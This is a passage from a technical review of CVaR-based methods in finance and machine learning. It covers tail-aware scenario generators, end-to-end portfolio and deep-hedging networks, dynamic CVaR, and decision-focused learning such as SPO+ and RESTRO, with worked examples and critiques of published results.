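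The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the person checking the forecasts may also use VaR. A bank that can forecast CVaR can normally forecast VaR too, so this is a small demand. Scoring the two forecasts jointly has removed the theoretical objection to comparing two models' CVaR forecasts. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) distinguishes model comparison, for which elicitability is generally accepted as helpful, from the traditional test of whether a single model is correct.

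The larger practical difficulty is that few days fall in the tail. Suppose losses are independent and normal with mean zero, and α = 0.95. Two forecasters both know the true VaR, but one forecasts CVaR correctly and the other always forecasts it 5% too high. Under the logarithmic score, the average difference between their scores reaches two standard errors only after about 9,400 trading days, or 37 years. If the second forecast is 20% too high, about 650 days are enough. A few years of data are therefore too little to rank two good CVaR models, though they can reveal a bad one.

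### Generators trained for accurate tails

An optimiser needs scenarios for all assets together, which a VaR and CVaR forecast for one portfolio does not provide. A generative model learns to produce new scenarios that resemble historical ones. Ordinary training weights every example equally, so the few extreme months have little influence on the model.

One remedy is to train the generator on the joint score. Tail-GAN compares the VaR and CVaR of a fixed set of benchmark portfolios under generated and real returns. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) makes the scenarios depend on current conditions and replaces the fixed set with an adversary that searches for the policies on which the generator's risk estimates are worst. The paper argues that matching the tails alone is not enough, because many risk measures depend on the whole distribution.

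### MARCD

Alzahrani (2025), in *Multi-Agent Regime-Conditioned Diffusion (MARCD) for CVaR-Constrained Portfolio Decisions*, generates return scenarios with a diffusion model. The model learns to remove noise added to real returns, then creates new scenarios by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The generator also uses a separate model's estimate of which of three market regimes currently applies. An optimiser then chooses the portfolio weights that minimise a mixture of CVaR, variance and negative expected return.

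The ordinary training objective is the average squared error in predicting the noise. MARCD multiplies this error by 1 + η on a chosen share q of the days, with η between 1 and 3 and q between 5% and 10%. With η = 3 and q = 5%, the chosen days get 17% of the total weight, whereas CVaR training would give the tail all of it. MARCD also chooses the days by how the market moved, not by the size of the model's error as CVaR training does.

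The published formula does not match its stated purpose. It calculates each day's worst single-asset loss and gives extra weight to the days when that loss is among the lowest 5% to 10%, when even the worst asset did well. This may be a sign error in the text, but if the code follows the formula, training emphasised the wrong end of the distribution.

Alzahrani trained the generator on daily data for ten exchange-traded funds from 2005 to 2018, used 2019 for validation and tested on 2020 to 2025. The error in the scenarios' 95% CVaR was 15 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), compared with 17 for TimeVAE (another neural generator), 33 for TimeGAN and 39 for resampled blocks of past returns. The lead over TimeVAE is small, and TimeVAE did slightly better on a test of VaR.

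The portfolio results look stronger. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the annual return divided by its volatility, and the maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak. The Black-Litterman portfolio here starts from market weights, and risk parity gives each asset the same share of total risk.

| Portfolio, 2020–2025 | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| MARCD | 1.23 | 9.3% |
| MARCD without market regimes | 1.13 | 11.3% |
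| MARCD without CVaR in the optimiser | 1.12 | 14.6% |
| Black-Litterman | 1.02 | 14.1% |
| Risk parity | 0.88 | 14.9% |
| Equal weights | 0.72 | 21.2% |

Removing CVaR from the optimiser eliminates the drawdown advantage over Black-Litterman, so much of the gain probably comes from the optimiser's objective. Alzahrani did not test a version without the tail weight or feed scenarios from TimeVAE or TimeGAN to the same optimiser. The results therefore do not show whether modelling the tails better improved the portfolio.

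The 9.3% may also be too low an estimate of the method's drawdown. Alzahrani tried eight other settings of the number of regimes, confidence level, turnover cap and weight on generated data, all on the same test period. Each had a larger drawdown, between 10.0% and 11.8%. About 11% is a more cautious estimate, and it is still below 14.1%.

### CVaR-GPA

Gamage, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, correct the output of a generator that someone else has already trained. Their algorithm, CVaR-GPA, starts from a set of generated scenarios and moves them in small steps to reduce

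D + λ (CVaR of the real data − CVaR of the generated data)²

where D measures the difference between the two distributions as a whole, and λ sets the weight of the tail term. Here CVaR is a number to match. The "loss" inside it is the length of the vector of returns, so a month in which every asset rises by 20% counts as much as one in which every asset falls by 20%.

At each step, the tail term uses sigmoid weights like those in RESTRO to push the longest vectors outwards if the generated CVaR is too low and inwards if it is too high. It pushes each vector along its own direction, so it scales all of a scenario's returns by the same factor, and only D can change which assets fall together. The method needs no access to the original generator's parameters.

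Gamage and colleagues set α so that the tail holds just three samples. On simulated data with 5,000 samples and extremely fat tails, this reduced the overall error from 7.13 to 1.08, while a tail of 250 samples reduced it only to 6.01. Many different distributions have the same CVaR at a moderate level, so matching it does little to constrain the most extreme values.

The financial test applied the correction to seven existing generators, using 1,182 months of returns on the 25 Fama-French portfolios of US shares. The tail error, which compares the probabilities of exceeding 20 high thresholds on a logarithmic scale, fell from between 0.43 and 3.89 to between 0.10 and 0.14. An error of 0.10 means that a typical exceedance probability is wrong by about 10%. Across four data sets, including river flows, the method reduced 55 of 56 error figures, and the tail error fell by a factor of 9.8 on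 average.

These figures measure how closely the scenarios fit the same sample that guided the correction. A copy of the historical record would have zero error, so the test does not show that the new scenarios describe future months better than the record does. The theory from Gamage and colleagues doesn't settle this either. They prove a bound on the error in estimating the target CVaR that does not grow with the number of assets but contains the factor 1/(1−α). With three samples in the tail, this factor is N/3, so the bound grows with the length of the record.

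Gamage and colleagues did not optimise a portfolio. Testing whether the correction helps an investor would require solving the same CVaR programme once with the original scenarios and once with the corrected ones, then comparing the two portfolios' losses in later months.

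## Training a network to choose weights or hedges

A scenario generator and an optimiser are separate programs, and errors in the first pass into the second. One network can replace both if it reads market data and outputs the portfolio weights itself. A training step then works as follows:

1. The network reads data up to some date, such as recent returns and trading volumes, and outputs a score sⱼ for each asset j.
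2. The softmax function turns the scores into weights: wⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(sₗ/τ) over all assets l.
3. The weights and the market's actual returns on the following days give the portfolio's losses.
4. The training algorithm computes the CVaR of these losses and its gradient, and adjusts the network's parameters.

Softmax weights are always positive and add up to one, so the network needs no separate rule against short selling. A higher temperature τ makes the portfolio less concentrated. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give weights of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at τ = 1, and 59.6%, 27.6% and 12.8% at τ = 1.3.

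A higher score means a larger holding, but the objective does not include the error between the scores and later returns. Adding 5 to every score changes neither the weights nor the loss.

The gradient of CVaR with respect to the score sⱼ is

−(wⱼ/τ) × (average over the tail days of asset j's return minus the portfolio's return).

Training therefore raises the scores of assets that beat the portfolio on its worst days. Suppose τ = 1, the weights are those above, and the three assets return −4%, −1% and 2% on the only tail day. The portfolio returns −2.73%, and the gradients are 0.85, −0.42 and −0.43, so the first score falls and the other two rise. The third asset did much better than the second, but their scores rise by almost the same amount because the third asset's weight is only 9%. If an asset's weight is close to zero, its score hardly moves, however well it would have protected the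 portfolio.

### The Signature-Informed Transformer

*Signature-Informed Transformer for Asset Allocation* (Hwang and Zohren, 2025) trained a network of this kind on daily share prices. A transformer uses attention, in which each item (here, each share) takes in information from the others in proportion to learned attention weights.

A path signature is a list of numbers that summarises the shape of a price path. Its first-level terms are the net price changes. The second-level terms for two shares with paths X¹ and X² give the signed area

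A = ∫ X¹ dX² − ∫ X² dX¹,

which indicates which share moved first. If the first rises by 1 and the second follows with a rise of 1, A = 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 1. In the opposite order A is −1, and if both rise together it is 0. The network computes signature terms for every pair of shares and adds a learned function of them to the attention scores. A learned factor γ, called the gate, sets how much this addition counts.

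On each decision date the network outputs K sets of weights, one for each of the next K periods. The objective is the CVaR of the K losses in that window, averaged over all training windows, so the tail is per-context. Hwang and Zohren describe the rebalancing as monthly but state neither K nor α. If K is 21 trading days and α is 0.95, the tail holds 1.05 losses, so the CVaR gives 95% of its weight to the worst day and 5% to the second worst. Training would then minimise little more than the average loss on the worst day of each month. In a month like October 2008, which had many large falls, those other than the worst would barely affect the objective.

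The training data ran from 2000 to 2016, the validation data from 2017 to 2019 and the test data from 2020 to 2024. The table compares results on 40 large US shares for the full network and for versions that each lack one part.

| Version | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Final wealth per 1 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, trained on CVaR | 0.672 | 36.1% | 1.79 |
| Trained on mean return instead | 0.569 | 37.0% | 1.64 |
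| No attention between shares | 0.528 | 33.4% | 1.54 |
| No signature term | 0.605 | 34.3% | 1.68 |
| Signature term without the gate | 0.525 | 34.7% | 1.55 |

Equal weights had a Sharpe ratio of 0.576, the minimum-variance portfolio 0.415 and the classical CVaR portfolio 0.153. The classical CVaR portfolio is subject to the estimation errors described earlier. Training on mean return was therefore no better than equal weights, while training on CVaR was clearly better. With 50 shares, the gap between the two training objectives was wider, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.772 for CVaR and 0.592 for mean return.

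### What the CVaR objective contributed

Mean return ignores risk, while the Sharpe ratio divides return by volatility, so the comparison shows that some penalty on risk during training helped. Hwang and Zohren did not test whether a tail penalty is better than a penalty on variance. They call the objective the most critical element of the design, but on the 40 shares, removing either attention between shares or the gate lowered the Sharpe ratio more than changing the objective did.

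There is little evidence about the tail itself because realised CVaR is not one of the four main metrics. These are the Sharpe ratio, the Sortino ratio (which counts only downside volatility), maximum drawdown and final wealth. Drawdown is the closest substitute, though it also depends on the order of the losses. With the CVaR objective, drawdown was 0.8 percentage points smaller on the 40 shares, which was not statistically significant, and 3.4 points smaller on the 50 shares, which was significant. The minimum-variance portfolio had a smaller drawdown than the network on the 40 shares (27.4%), 30 US shares, two groups from the Dow Jones index and two groups of Chinese shares.

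The gap of 0.10 between the Sharpe ratios on the 40 shares could also be due to luck. If the returns of two portfolios have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between their Sharpe ratios over five years has a standard error of about 0.14. Luck is a less likely explanation for the network's overall performance, because the network had the highest Sharpe ratio on all the other groups except the ten Dow shares, where minimum variance was slightly ahead (1.039 against 1.031). However, those tests did not include the version trained on mean return.

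To separate the effect of the objective from that of the network design, Hwang and Zohren trained each of eight general forecasting networks in two ways, either on the portfolio objective or to predict returns that were then fed into a CVaR programme. Sharpe ratios were consistently higher with the portfolio objective.

They also justify choosing CVaR with a theorem that if one portfolio loses at least d less than another in every state of the world, its CVaR is at least d lower. The same is true of VaR and the average loss, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer CVaR to either.

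### CVaR as one term among several

*Financially Guided Deep Portfolio Optimization* (Fernandes and Desell, 2026) uses CVaR as a penalty alongside other objectives. Its networks take 180 days of data on 50 US shares and set weights for the next 60 trading days. The best objective combined the Omega ratio (total gains divided by total losses), CVaR and a term that spreads risk evenly across the shares. At α = 0.95, the tail of each 60-day window contains only three days.

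The CVaR term is the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula with two changes. The threshold ζ is the 95% quantile of the window's losses, which the training algorithm treats as a constant. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), replaces max(x, 0) to smooth its kink at zero.

The smoothing may have removed the focus on the tail. This would happen if the code uses returns as fractions and the softplus sharpness of 1 that the paper gives for its Sharpe-ratio term. A day's weight in the gradient is proportional to the slope of softplus, which would then rise from 0 to 1 over a range of several units, while daily losses are around 0.01. A loss 0.05 above the threshold would get a slope of 0.512, and one 0.05 below it would get 0.488, so all 60 days would count almost equally. The CVaR estimate would also be about 13.7, when the true value is around 0.03. Fernandes and Desell then divide the term by the portfolio's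 volatility, and with such a large numerator a more volatile portfolio would get a lower penalty. A sharpness of 1,000 would fix this.

The test results do not suggest strong control of the tail:

| Portfolio, 2022–2023 | Total return | Sharpe ratio | 95% daily CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network (mean of 30 runs) | 7.9% | 0.29 | 2.86% |
| S&P 500 | −4.5% | −0.02 | 2.84% |
| Equal weights | −10.0% | −0.20 | 2.55% |
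| Minimum variance | −9.0% | −0.26 | 2.10% |

All six networks that reached the test had a higher CVaR than equal weights, and one reached 5.76%. Three of the six lost money. The best network's return is impressive for a falling market, but the contribution of the CVaR term is unknown because both objectives with reported test results include it. Fernandes and Desell tried 16 combinations of metrics early on but report test results only for the two objectives that did well in validation. Their confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio, 0.22 to 0.36, covers only the variation between training runs. The standard error from having just 480 days of returns is about 0.72.

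### Deep hedging

A bank that sells an option can use a network to decide how many shares to hold against it. *Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood, 2019) introduced this method, with CVaR as one possible objective. In an idealised market without trading costs or price jumps, continuous trading can reproduce the option's payoff exactly. In practice, trading is periodic and costs money, so some risk remains and the bank has to choose which risk to bear.

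A model first simulates many price paths. At each trading date the network takes the share price, the time left and its current holding as inputs, and outputs a new holding. At expiry, the loss on a path is the option payoff plus trading costs minus trading gains. Training minimises the CVaR of this loss over the paths, with ζ as an extra parameter. Simulation provides far more tail examples than a historical record, but these examples are only as realistic as the model.

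The lowest CVaR a hedge can reach also gives a price. A premium of p lowers CVaR by exactly p (translation invariance), so a premium equal to the lowest CVaR brings it to zero. Suppose a share costs 100 and next month will cost 120, 100 or 80, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. A bank sells the right to buy it at 100. With half a share, the bank loses 10 before the premium if the share rises or falls, and nothing if it stays at 100. At α = 0.75 the CVaR is 10, and any other holding gives a higher CVaR. The bank would therefore charge 10, twice the option's expected payoff of 5. If the bank could also reach a negative CVaR by trading without the option, it would charge the lowest CVaR with the option minus the lowest CVaR without it.

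Zhang and Godin's hedging experiment used a one-year call on a basket of four bank shares, with a model price of 12.04. When the hedging network was trained on CVaR at α = 0.95, the seller's loss before the premium had a CVaR of about 16.4. A seller who wanted a CVaR of zero would therefore charge roughly a third more than the model price.

### When a hedge becomes a bet

One objection to deep hedging is that the network also speculates. Suppose the hedge leaves a normal risk with standard deviation s, and the bank can add an independent normal bet with standard deviation b and an expected gain of m × b. Total CVaR is then

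−m b + c √(s² + b²),

where c is 2.063 at α = 0.95. For a small bet, the expected gain grows in proportion to b while the added risk grows only with b². Some bet therefore always lowers CVaR, and the best size is b = m s / √(c² − m²). With m = 0.1, b is 4.9% of s at α = 0.95, but 12.6% at α = 0.5, where c is 0.798. If m is greater than c, the bet has no upper limit, as in the linear programmes without a finite solution.

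The formula also suggests three ways to limit the bet. A high α keeps it small, and trading costs above the expected gain make it unprofitable. Simulating prices whose expected return equals the interest rate removes the incentive to bet.

The hedging test by Pérez Mendoza and Godin shows the effect. Their simulated share has an expected return of about 6% a year, mostly from rare upward jumps, while cash earns 0.5%. The option is a three-month call with a strike price of 140 on a share priced at 100, and it is worth about 0.5 under their model. Both of their networks gained 1.31 on average. Most of that gain must have come from holding the share, with its high expected return, because the premium is too small to explain it.

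Pérez Mendoza and Godin also cap the network's leverage to prevent doubling strategies, which raise the position after every loss to win the money back. Suppose a trader bets 1 on a fair coin and doubles the stake after each loss, stopping at the first win or after ten rounds. The trader wins 1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and otherwise loses 1,023. The true 99.9% CVaR is about 999, but a batch of 500 simulated paths has a 61% chance of containing no losing path, and the CVaR estimated from it is then a gain of 1. Training on such batches would often favour doubling.

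### Time inconsistency and dynamic CVaR

A plan that minimises CVaR today may require a later decision that the hedger, still minimising CVaR, would then reject. Suppose a bank receives bad news next week with probability 10%, and otherwise loses nothing. After bad news, it can either leave its position open, which loses 10 with probability 80% and 40 with probability 20%, or insure it at a cost of 20.

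| | Leave open | Insure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% CVaR today | 16 | 20 |
| 90% CVaR after bad news | 40 | 20 |

Today, the worst 10% of outcomes are all the outcomes that follow bad news, and their average loss is lower if the position stays open. After bad news, the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes are all losses of 40, so insuring looks better.

The threshold ζ explains the switch. The plan made today penalises only losses above a ζ between 0 and 10. After bad news, every possible loss exceeds ζ, so the plan minimises the expected loss regardless of risk. After good news, the plan ignores any risk that keeps the loss below ζ. The plan is therefore optimal only for a bank that commits to it in advance. According to Zhang and Godin, Godin proved in 2016 that, under technical conditions, such a plan is consistent with a CVaR whose confidence level varies over time. In the example, the level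 drops from 0.9 to 0 after bad news.

Dynamic CVaR keeps the level fixed and works backwards from expiry. The risk at each date is the CVaR of the next period's cost plus the risk at the following date:

Vₜ = CVaRₜ(cₜ₊₁ + Vₜ₊₁)

In the example, insuring gives a risk of 20 after bad news and 0 otherwise, so today's dynamic CVaR is 20. Leaving the position open gives 40. The bank decides to insure today and still prefers that choice next week.

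Zhang and Godin trained one network on dynamic CVaR, using the logarithmic score, and another on the ordinary, static CVaR of the final loss. Both networks trained on the one-year option with α = 0.95 and traded daily, at a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded. The table gives the 95% CVaR of the final loss when each network hedged options of different lengths.

| Months to expiry | Static network | Dynamic network |
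|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| 10 | 4.16 | 4.34 |
| 8 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 4.35 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 3.58 |

The static network did better on the one-year option, as expected, because that was the quantity it minimised. The dynamic network did better on options of eight months or less, by a margin that grew as the maturity shortened. Because of its caution, the dynamic network lost 1.11 on average on the one-year option, while the static network gained 0.22.

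The comparison probably understates what a static hedger can do, because Zhang and Godin leave accumulated cash out of the network's inputs. They justify this by the translation invariance of CVaR. That argument works for dynamic CVaR, but the best static decision depends on how close the accumulated loss already is to ζ.

Dynamic CVaR is too conservative to set prices. For 252 independent normal daily losses, it adds up the CVaR of every day, while static CVaR grows only with the square root of the number of days. The dynamic figure is therefore about 16 times as large. On the basket option, the dynamic network's estimate of its risk was 137, and a slower method based on nested simulations gave 150. A seller could buy the basket for 100 and hold it until expiry, and would never lose much more than 100, even with interest and trading costs. Either the trained hedge is far from the best one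 for its own objective, or both estimates are much too high.

### Training at very high confidence levels

Zhang and Godin also trained static networks at four confidence levels, and measured each network's CVaR on 10,000 new paths:

| α in training | 95% CVaR | 97.5% CVaR | 99% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.925 | 4.09 | 4.62 | 5.29 |
| 0.95 | 4.16 | 4.65 | 5.26 |
| 0.975 | 4.34 | 4.81 | 5.36 |
| 0.99 | 7.60 | 8.48 | 9.42 |

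The network trained at 0.925 had a lower 95% CVaR than the one trained at 0.95, and a lower 97.5% CVaR than the one trained at 0.975. Training at 0.99 gave a 99% CVaR almost 80% higher than training at 0.95 did. Zhang and Godin suggest that too few tail paths made the training unstable. The small differences between the first three rows may be noise, but the last row shows that a hedger who cares about the worst 1% of outcomes can do much better by training on the worst 5%.

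Pérez Mendoza and Godin repeated their comparison of ordinary CVaR with the extreme-value method at the higher level α = 0.999, using 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths, which put between 50 and 400 paths in the tail. More paths did not clearly improve either network. At every size, the extreme-value method still did better on the test paths with extreme option payoffs.

The paths with the highest payoffs are not necessarily the ones with the largest hedging losses, because a bank that holds shares also loses when the price falls. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also did not train a network on ordinary CVaR at a lower level such as 0.95, although the results for the basket option suggest it would be a strong competitor.

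## Training a forecaster that feeds a portfolio optimiser

The networks in the previous section output weights or hedges directly. Many investors prefer to keep a separate optimiser, which enforces every limit exactly. In the usual arrangement, called predict-then-optimise, a model forecasts each asset's return and the optimiser treats the forecasts as the true returns. The model normally learns by minimising the mean squared error of its forecasts, which does not account for how the optimiser will use them.

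Suppose asset A will return 1.0% and asset B 0.9%, and the optimiser puts all the money into the asset with the higher forecast. Forecasts of 0.94% for A and 0.95% for B have a mean squared error of 0.003, but they lead the optimiser to put everything into B. Forecasts of 3% for A and 0% for B have a mean squared error of 2.4, about 800 times as large, yet the optimiser buys A, the better asset.

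The regret from that mistake is only 0.1 percentage points, and in a choice like this it can never exceed the sum of the two forecast errors. Larger regret arises when the model is too simple, or has too little data, to forecast well everywhere. Training then has to accept errors somewhere, and minimising squared error may leave them where they harm the portfolio most.

For example, suppose a share returns −8% on average after a signal of 0, and 1% after a signal of 1 or 2. Cash returns 0%, and the forecast must be a straight-line function of the signal. The investor buys the share if its forecast return is positive.

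| Signal | True average return | Line with the lowest squared error | Same line raised by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −6.5 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Mean squared error | | 4.5 | 10.75 |
| Average regret | | 0.33 | 0 |

The best-fitting line keeps the investor in cash after a signal of 1, so the investor misses a gain. The raised line has more than twice the squared error but always leads to the right choice. A curve through all three points would also lead to the right choice every time, so minimising squared error and choosing correctly conflict here only because the model is too simple. Decision-focused learning trains the forecaster to reduce regret, which favours the raised line.

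### Why regret gives no gradient

The gradient of regret is a product of three slopes: regret with respect to the weights, the weights with respect to the forecasts, and the forecasts with respect to the model's parameters. The second slope is zero everywhere except at a tie between forecasts, where the weights jump and the slope does not exist. While B's forecast is above A's, the optimiser holds only B, so raising A's forecast from 0.94% to 0.945% does not change the weights. The gradient therefore gives no information about which direction to move the forecasts.

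The CVaR programme has the same problem when return forecasts enter its objective. In the earlier example with shares and bonds, the best share weight jumped from 23.1% to 100% as the trade-off between CVaR and expected return passed a critical value.

### The SPO+ loss

SPO+, a loss function that Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed, replaces regret with a quantity that has useful slopes. Write y for the true returns, ŷ for the forecasts, and w(·) for the weights that the optimiser would choose for given returns. The formula that Mandi and colleagues give for costs becomes, for returns,

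SPO+ = (2ŷ − y) · w(2ŷ − y) − (2ŷ − y) · w(y),

and a subgradient with respect to the forecasts is 2[w(2ŷ − y) − w(y)]. Each training example therefore needs an extra run of the optimiser, on the artificial returns 2ŷ − y. If the chosen weights differ from the best ones in hindsight, w(y), training raises the forecasts of assets that deserved more weight and lowers the others.

In the example, the artificial returns are 0.88% for A and 1.00% for B, so SPO+ is 0.12 and the subgradient is −2 for A and 2 for B. A step against the subgradient raises A's forecast and lowers B's. With two assets and a true lead of 0.1 for A over B, SPO+ depends only on A's forecast lead over B.

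| Forecast lead of A | Regret | SPO+ | Squared error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| −0.01 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 8.41 |

SPO+ is zero once the forecast lead reaches half the true lead, so training stops correcting forecasts that give the right choice by at least that margin. In the example with the signal, the raised line has an SPO+ of zero after each of the three signals.

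SPO+ is never less than the regret. The weights w(2ŷ − y) are optimal for the artificial returns 2ŷ − y, so replacing them with the actual decision w(ŷ) cannot raise the value of the formula. The replacement gives the regret plus 2ŷ · [w(ŷ) − w(y)], and the second term cannot be negative because w(ŷ) is optimal for ŷ.

### Smoothing the optimiser

Another approach subtracts a small penalty, (h/2) times the sum of squared weights, from the optimiser's objective. With two assets the weight of A becomes

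½ + (ŷ_A − ŷ_B)/(2h),

kept between 0 and 1. At h = 0.1, forecasts of 0.94 and 0.95 put 45% in A, and a small change in either forecast moves the weight. If the forecasts differ by more than 0.1, the weights are 0 and 1 again and the slope vanishes. A larger h widens the useful range but pulls the portfolio towards equal weights.

With more assets, the slopes come from the optimality conditions, which are equations that link the best weights, the forecasts and the binding limits. OptNet and CvxpyLayers differentiate these equations. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) showed in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* that the gradient of regret is then the forecast error, rescaled by the curvature of the objective, without the parts that the binding limits make irrelevant.

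In the example, the forecast errors are −0.06 for A and 0.05 for B. The weights must add up to one, so an error common to both forecasts has no effect. Subtracting the average error of −0.005 leaves −0.055 and 0.055, and dividing by h gives a gradient of −0.55 and 0.55. With more assets, the error of an asset that the ban on short selling holds at zero does not affect the gradient either.

PEAR computes this from a small system of equations with one row per binding limit. For purely linear problems, it adds back a fraction of the discarded error because the gradient is often too weak without it. On the paper's hardest simulated shortest-path test, PEAR's regret was 4.2% of the best achievable cost, compared with 4.4% for SPO+ and 15.4% for squared-error training.

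The derivation assumes that every binding limit affects the solution and that no binding limit duplicates another. Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks*, removed the need for these conditions. The smoothed optimiser picks the allowed portfolio closest to the vector ŷ/h, so it is a projection. If the rows of M hold the coefficients of the binding limits, the matrix of slopes of this projection is

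I − Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁺M,

where I is the identity matrix and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which exists even when some limits duplicate others. With three assets and the third stuck at zero, raising the first entry of ŷ/h by 0.1 raises the first weight by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05. At a kink the matrix is one of several valid choices, and Yang and colleagues proved that Adam, a standard training algorithm, still converges to a critical point of the loss under common assumptions.

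They tested the method on 493 shares from the S&P 500, with a minimum total weight for a group of favoured shares. It achieved a higher Sharpe ratio, violated the limits by less and trained faster than LinSATNet, which approximates the limits by repeated steps. Both networks trained on a mixture of forecast error and Sharpe ratio, so the test compares two ways of enforcing limits and does not measure the benefit of training on decisions.

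### CVaR inside the decision

A single forecast per asset has no tail, so an optimiser that minimises CVaR needs scenarios. *Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the forecaster with a generative model. For each decision, the model draws scenarios that fit the current data, and the optimiser finds the weights with the lowest CVaR over them.

Gen-DFL trains its generator to reduce a mixture of its ordinary fitting loss and the CVaR of its portfolio's shortfall, the amount by which the portfolio does worse than a benchmark. The benchmark is the portfolio with the lowest CVaR under the true distribution, chosen before returns are known. By subadditivity, the CVaR of the shortfall is at least the portfolio's CVaR minus the benchmark's, which cannot be negative. Only a portfolio with the lowest possible CVaR can therefore have a shortfall CVaR of zero, so the training target agrees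 with minimising tail losses.

The true distribution is unknown, and each day's data come with only one outcome. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second generator on the data beforehand and use it in place of the true distribution. They bound the resulting error by a constant times the distance between the two distributions, but their proof leaves out the factor 1/(1−α). For example, the distance between a guaranteed loss of zero and a 5% chance of a loss of 1 is only 0.05, but their 95% CVaRs differ by 1. At the 95% level, the second generator therefore has to be 20 times as accurate as the proof implies.

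The portfolio experiment used 50 assets with simulated returns and 320 training examples, and did not allow short selling. The returns depended on the input data through a polynomial, and a higher degree made the relation more curved. The table gives the average regret as a percentage of the benchmark's result. The robust layer is the method of Ma and colleagues, which optimises against a learned ambiguity set.

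| Degree | Gen-DFL | SPO+ | Robust layer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 6.92 | 8.30 | 16.90 |
| 4 | 3.81 | 7.23 | 7.41 | 14.89 |
| 6 | 4.31 | 7.01 | 8.56 | 16.02 |
| 8 | 3.59 | 6.98 | 8.65 | 16.17 |

Gen-DFL had roughly half the regret of SPO+, but this comparison does not measure tail risk because Wang and colleagues set the tail share to 1, which turns CVaR into the plain average. The investor's objective was then expected loss plus a known variance penalty, so the best portfolio depended only on the expected returns, and forecasting a full distribution offered no advantage in principle. Gen-DFL may have estimated the expected returns better, or the baselines may have lacked the variance penalty, since the paper defines predict-then-optimise with a linear objective and SPO+ requires one.

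On the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit), Gen-DFL and SPO+ did not differ significantly at any degree, although SPO+ had slightly lower regret at degree 6.

Wang and colleagues varied the tail share in a separate portfolio test. Generators trained at α = 0.5 did better than those trained at α = 0, and the gap widened as the evaluation moved further into the tail. This result is more relevant to CVaR, though α = 0.5 is still far from the usual 0.95.

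Training with 200 scenarios per decision took about 40 minutes on a laptop processor, compared with 8 minutes for a point forecaster, and 800 scenarios made training up to 20 times as slow. At α = 0.95, only ten of the 200 scenarios fall in the tail, for a portfolio of 50 assets.

### The tail of losses and the tail of regret

RESTRO, developed by Mandi and colleagues, keeps the point forecasts and the ordinary optimiser but puts CVaR in the training loss. It minimises the CVaR of regret, which can favour a different decision from the CVaR of losses. They show this with two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B′ normally takes 40 minutes, but there is a 10% chance that a fast tunnel is open and it takes 5.

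| | Route A | Route B′ |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time, tunnel closed (90%) | 30 | 40 |
| Travel time, tunnel open (10%) | 30 | 5 |
| 90% CVaR of travel time | 30 | 40 |
| Regret, tunnel closed | 0 | 10 |
| Regret, tunnel open | 25 | 0 |
| 90% CVaR of regret | 25 | 10 |

A has the lower CVaR of travel time, and B′ has the lower CVaR of regret. B′ takes 36.5 minutes on average, so a driver who minimises tail regret accepts a longer average journey and a longer worst case to avoid missing the open tunnel. Average regret and average travel time always rank the routes in the same order, because average regret on any route is its average travel time minus 27.5 minutes, the average for a driver with perfect hindsight.

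The same conflict arises in portfolios. Suppose cash returns nothing, and a share falls 10% with probability 10%, rises 2% with probability 80% and rises 20% with probability 10%. At α = 0.90, an investor who minimises the CVaR of losses holds only cash, and has a regret of 20 percentage points when the share rises 20%. With a fraction w in the share, regret is 10w points after the fall and 20(1−w) points after the 20% rise. The CVaR of regret is lowest at w = 2/3, where it is 6.67 points. The CVaR of losses there is also 6.67 points, compared with zero for cash.

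Mandi and colleagues see this as an argument against investors becoming too conservative. It also means that RESTRO does not produce a minimum-CVaR portfolio. An investor with a limit on losses, or a bank that must hold capital against them, needs to measure the tail of losses rather than regret, because regret counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss of the same size.

### RESTRO in practice

RESTRO multiplies each example's SPO+ gradient by its soft tail weight, so examples with a large SPO+ loss count for more. SPO+ is never below regret, so reducing the CVaR of SPO+ lowers an upper bound on the CVaR of regret. The formal guarantee also includes an allowance for the gap between training and new data. With 800 examples, α = 0.9 and 95% confidence, one part of that allowance is 43% of the largest possible SPO+ loss, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

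Mandi and colleagues first used standard simulated data, where all assets have the same kind of distribution. They then gave some assets a different distribution, in which the expected return doubles with probability 80% and changes sign with probability 20%. These assets return 40% more on average but sometimes lose money. The route and knapsack problems included similar options. The forecasters were trained on 800 examples and tested on 1,000 new cases. The table gives the 90% CVaR of regret, pooled over those cases and averaged over five runs.

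| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | RESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 assets, standard data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 assets, with traps | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Shortest path, standard data | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Shortest path, with traps | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack, standard data | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Knapsack, with traps | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |

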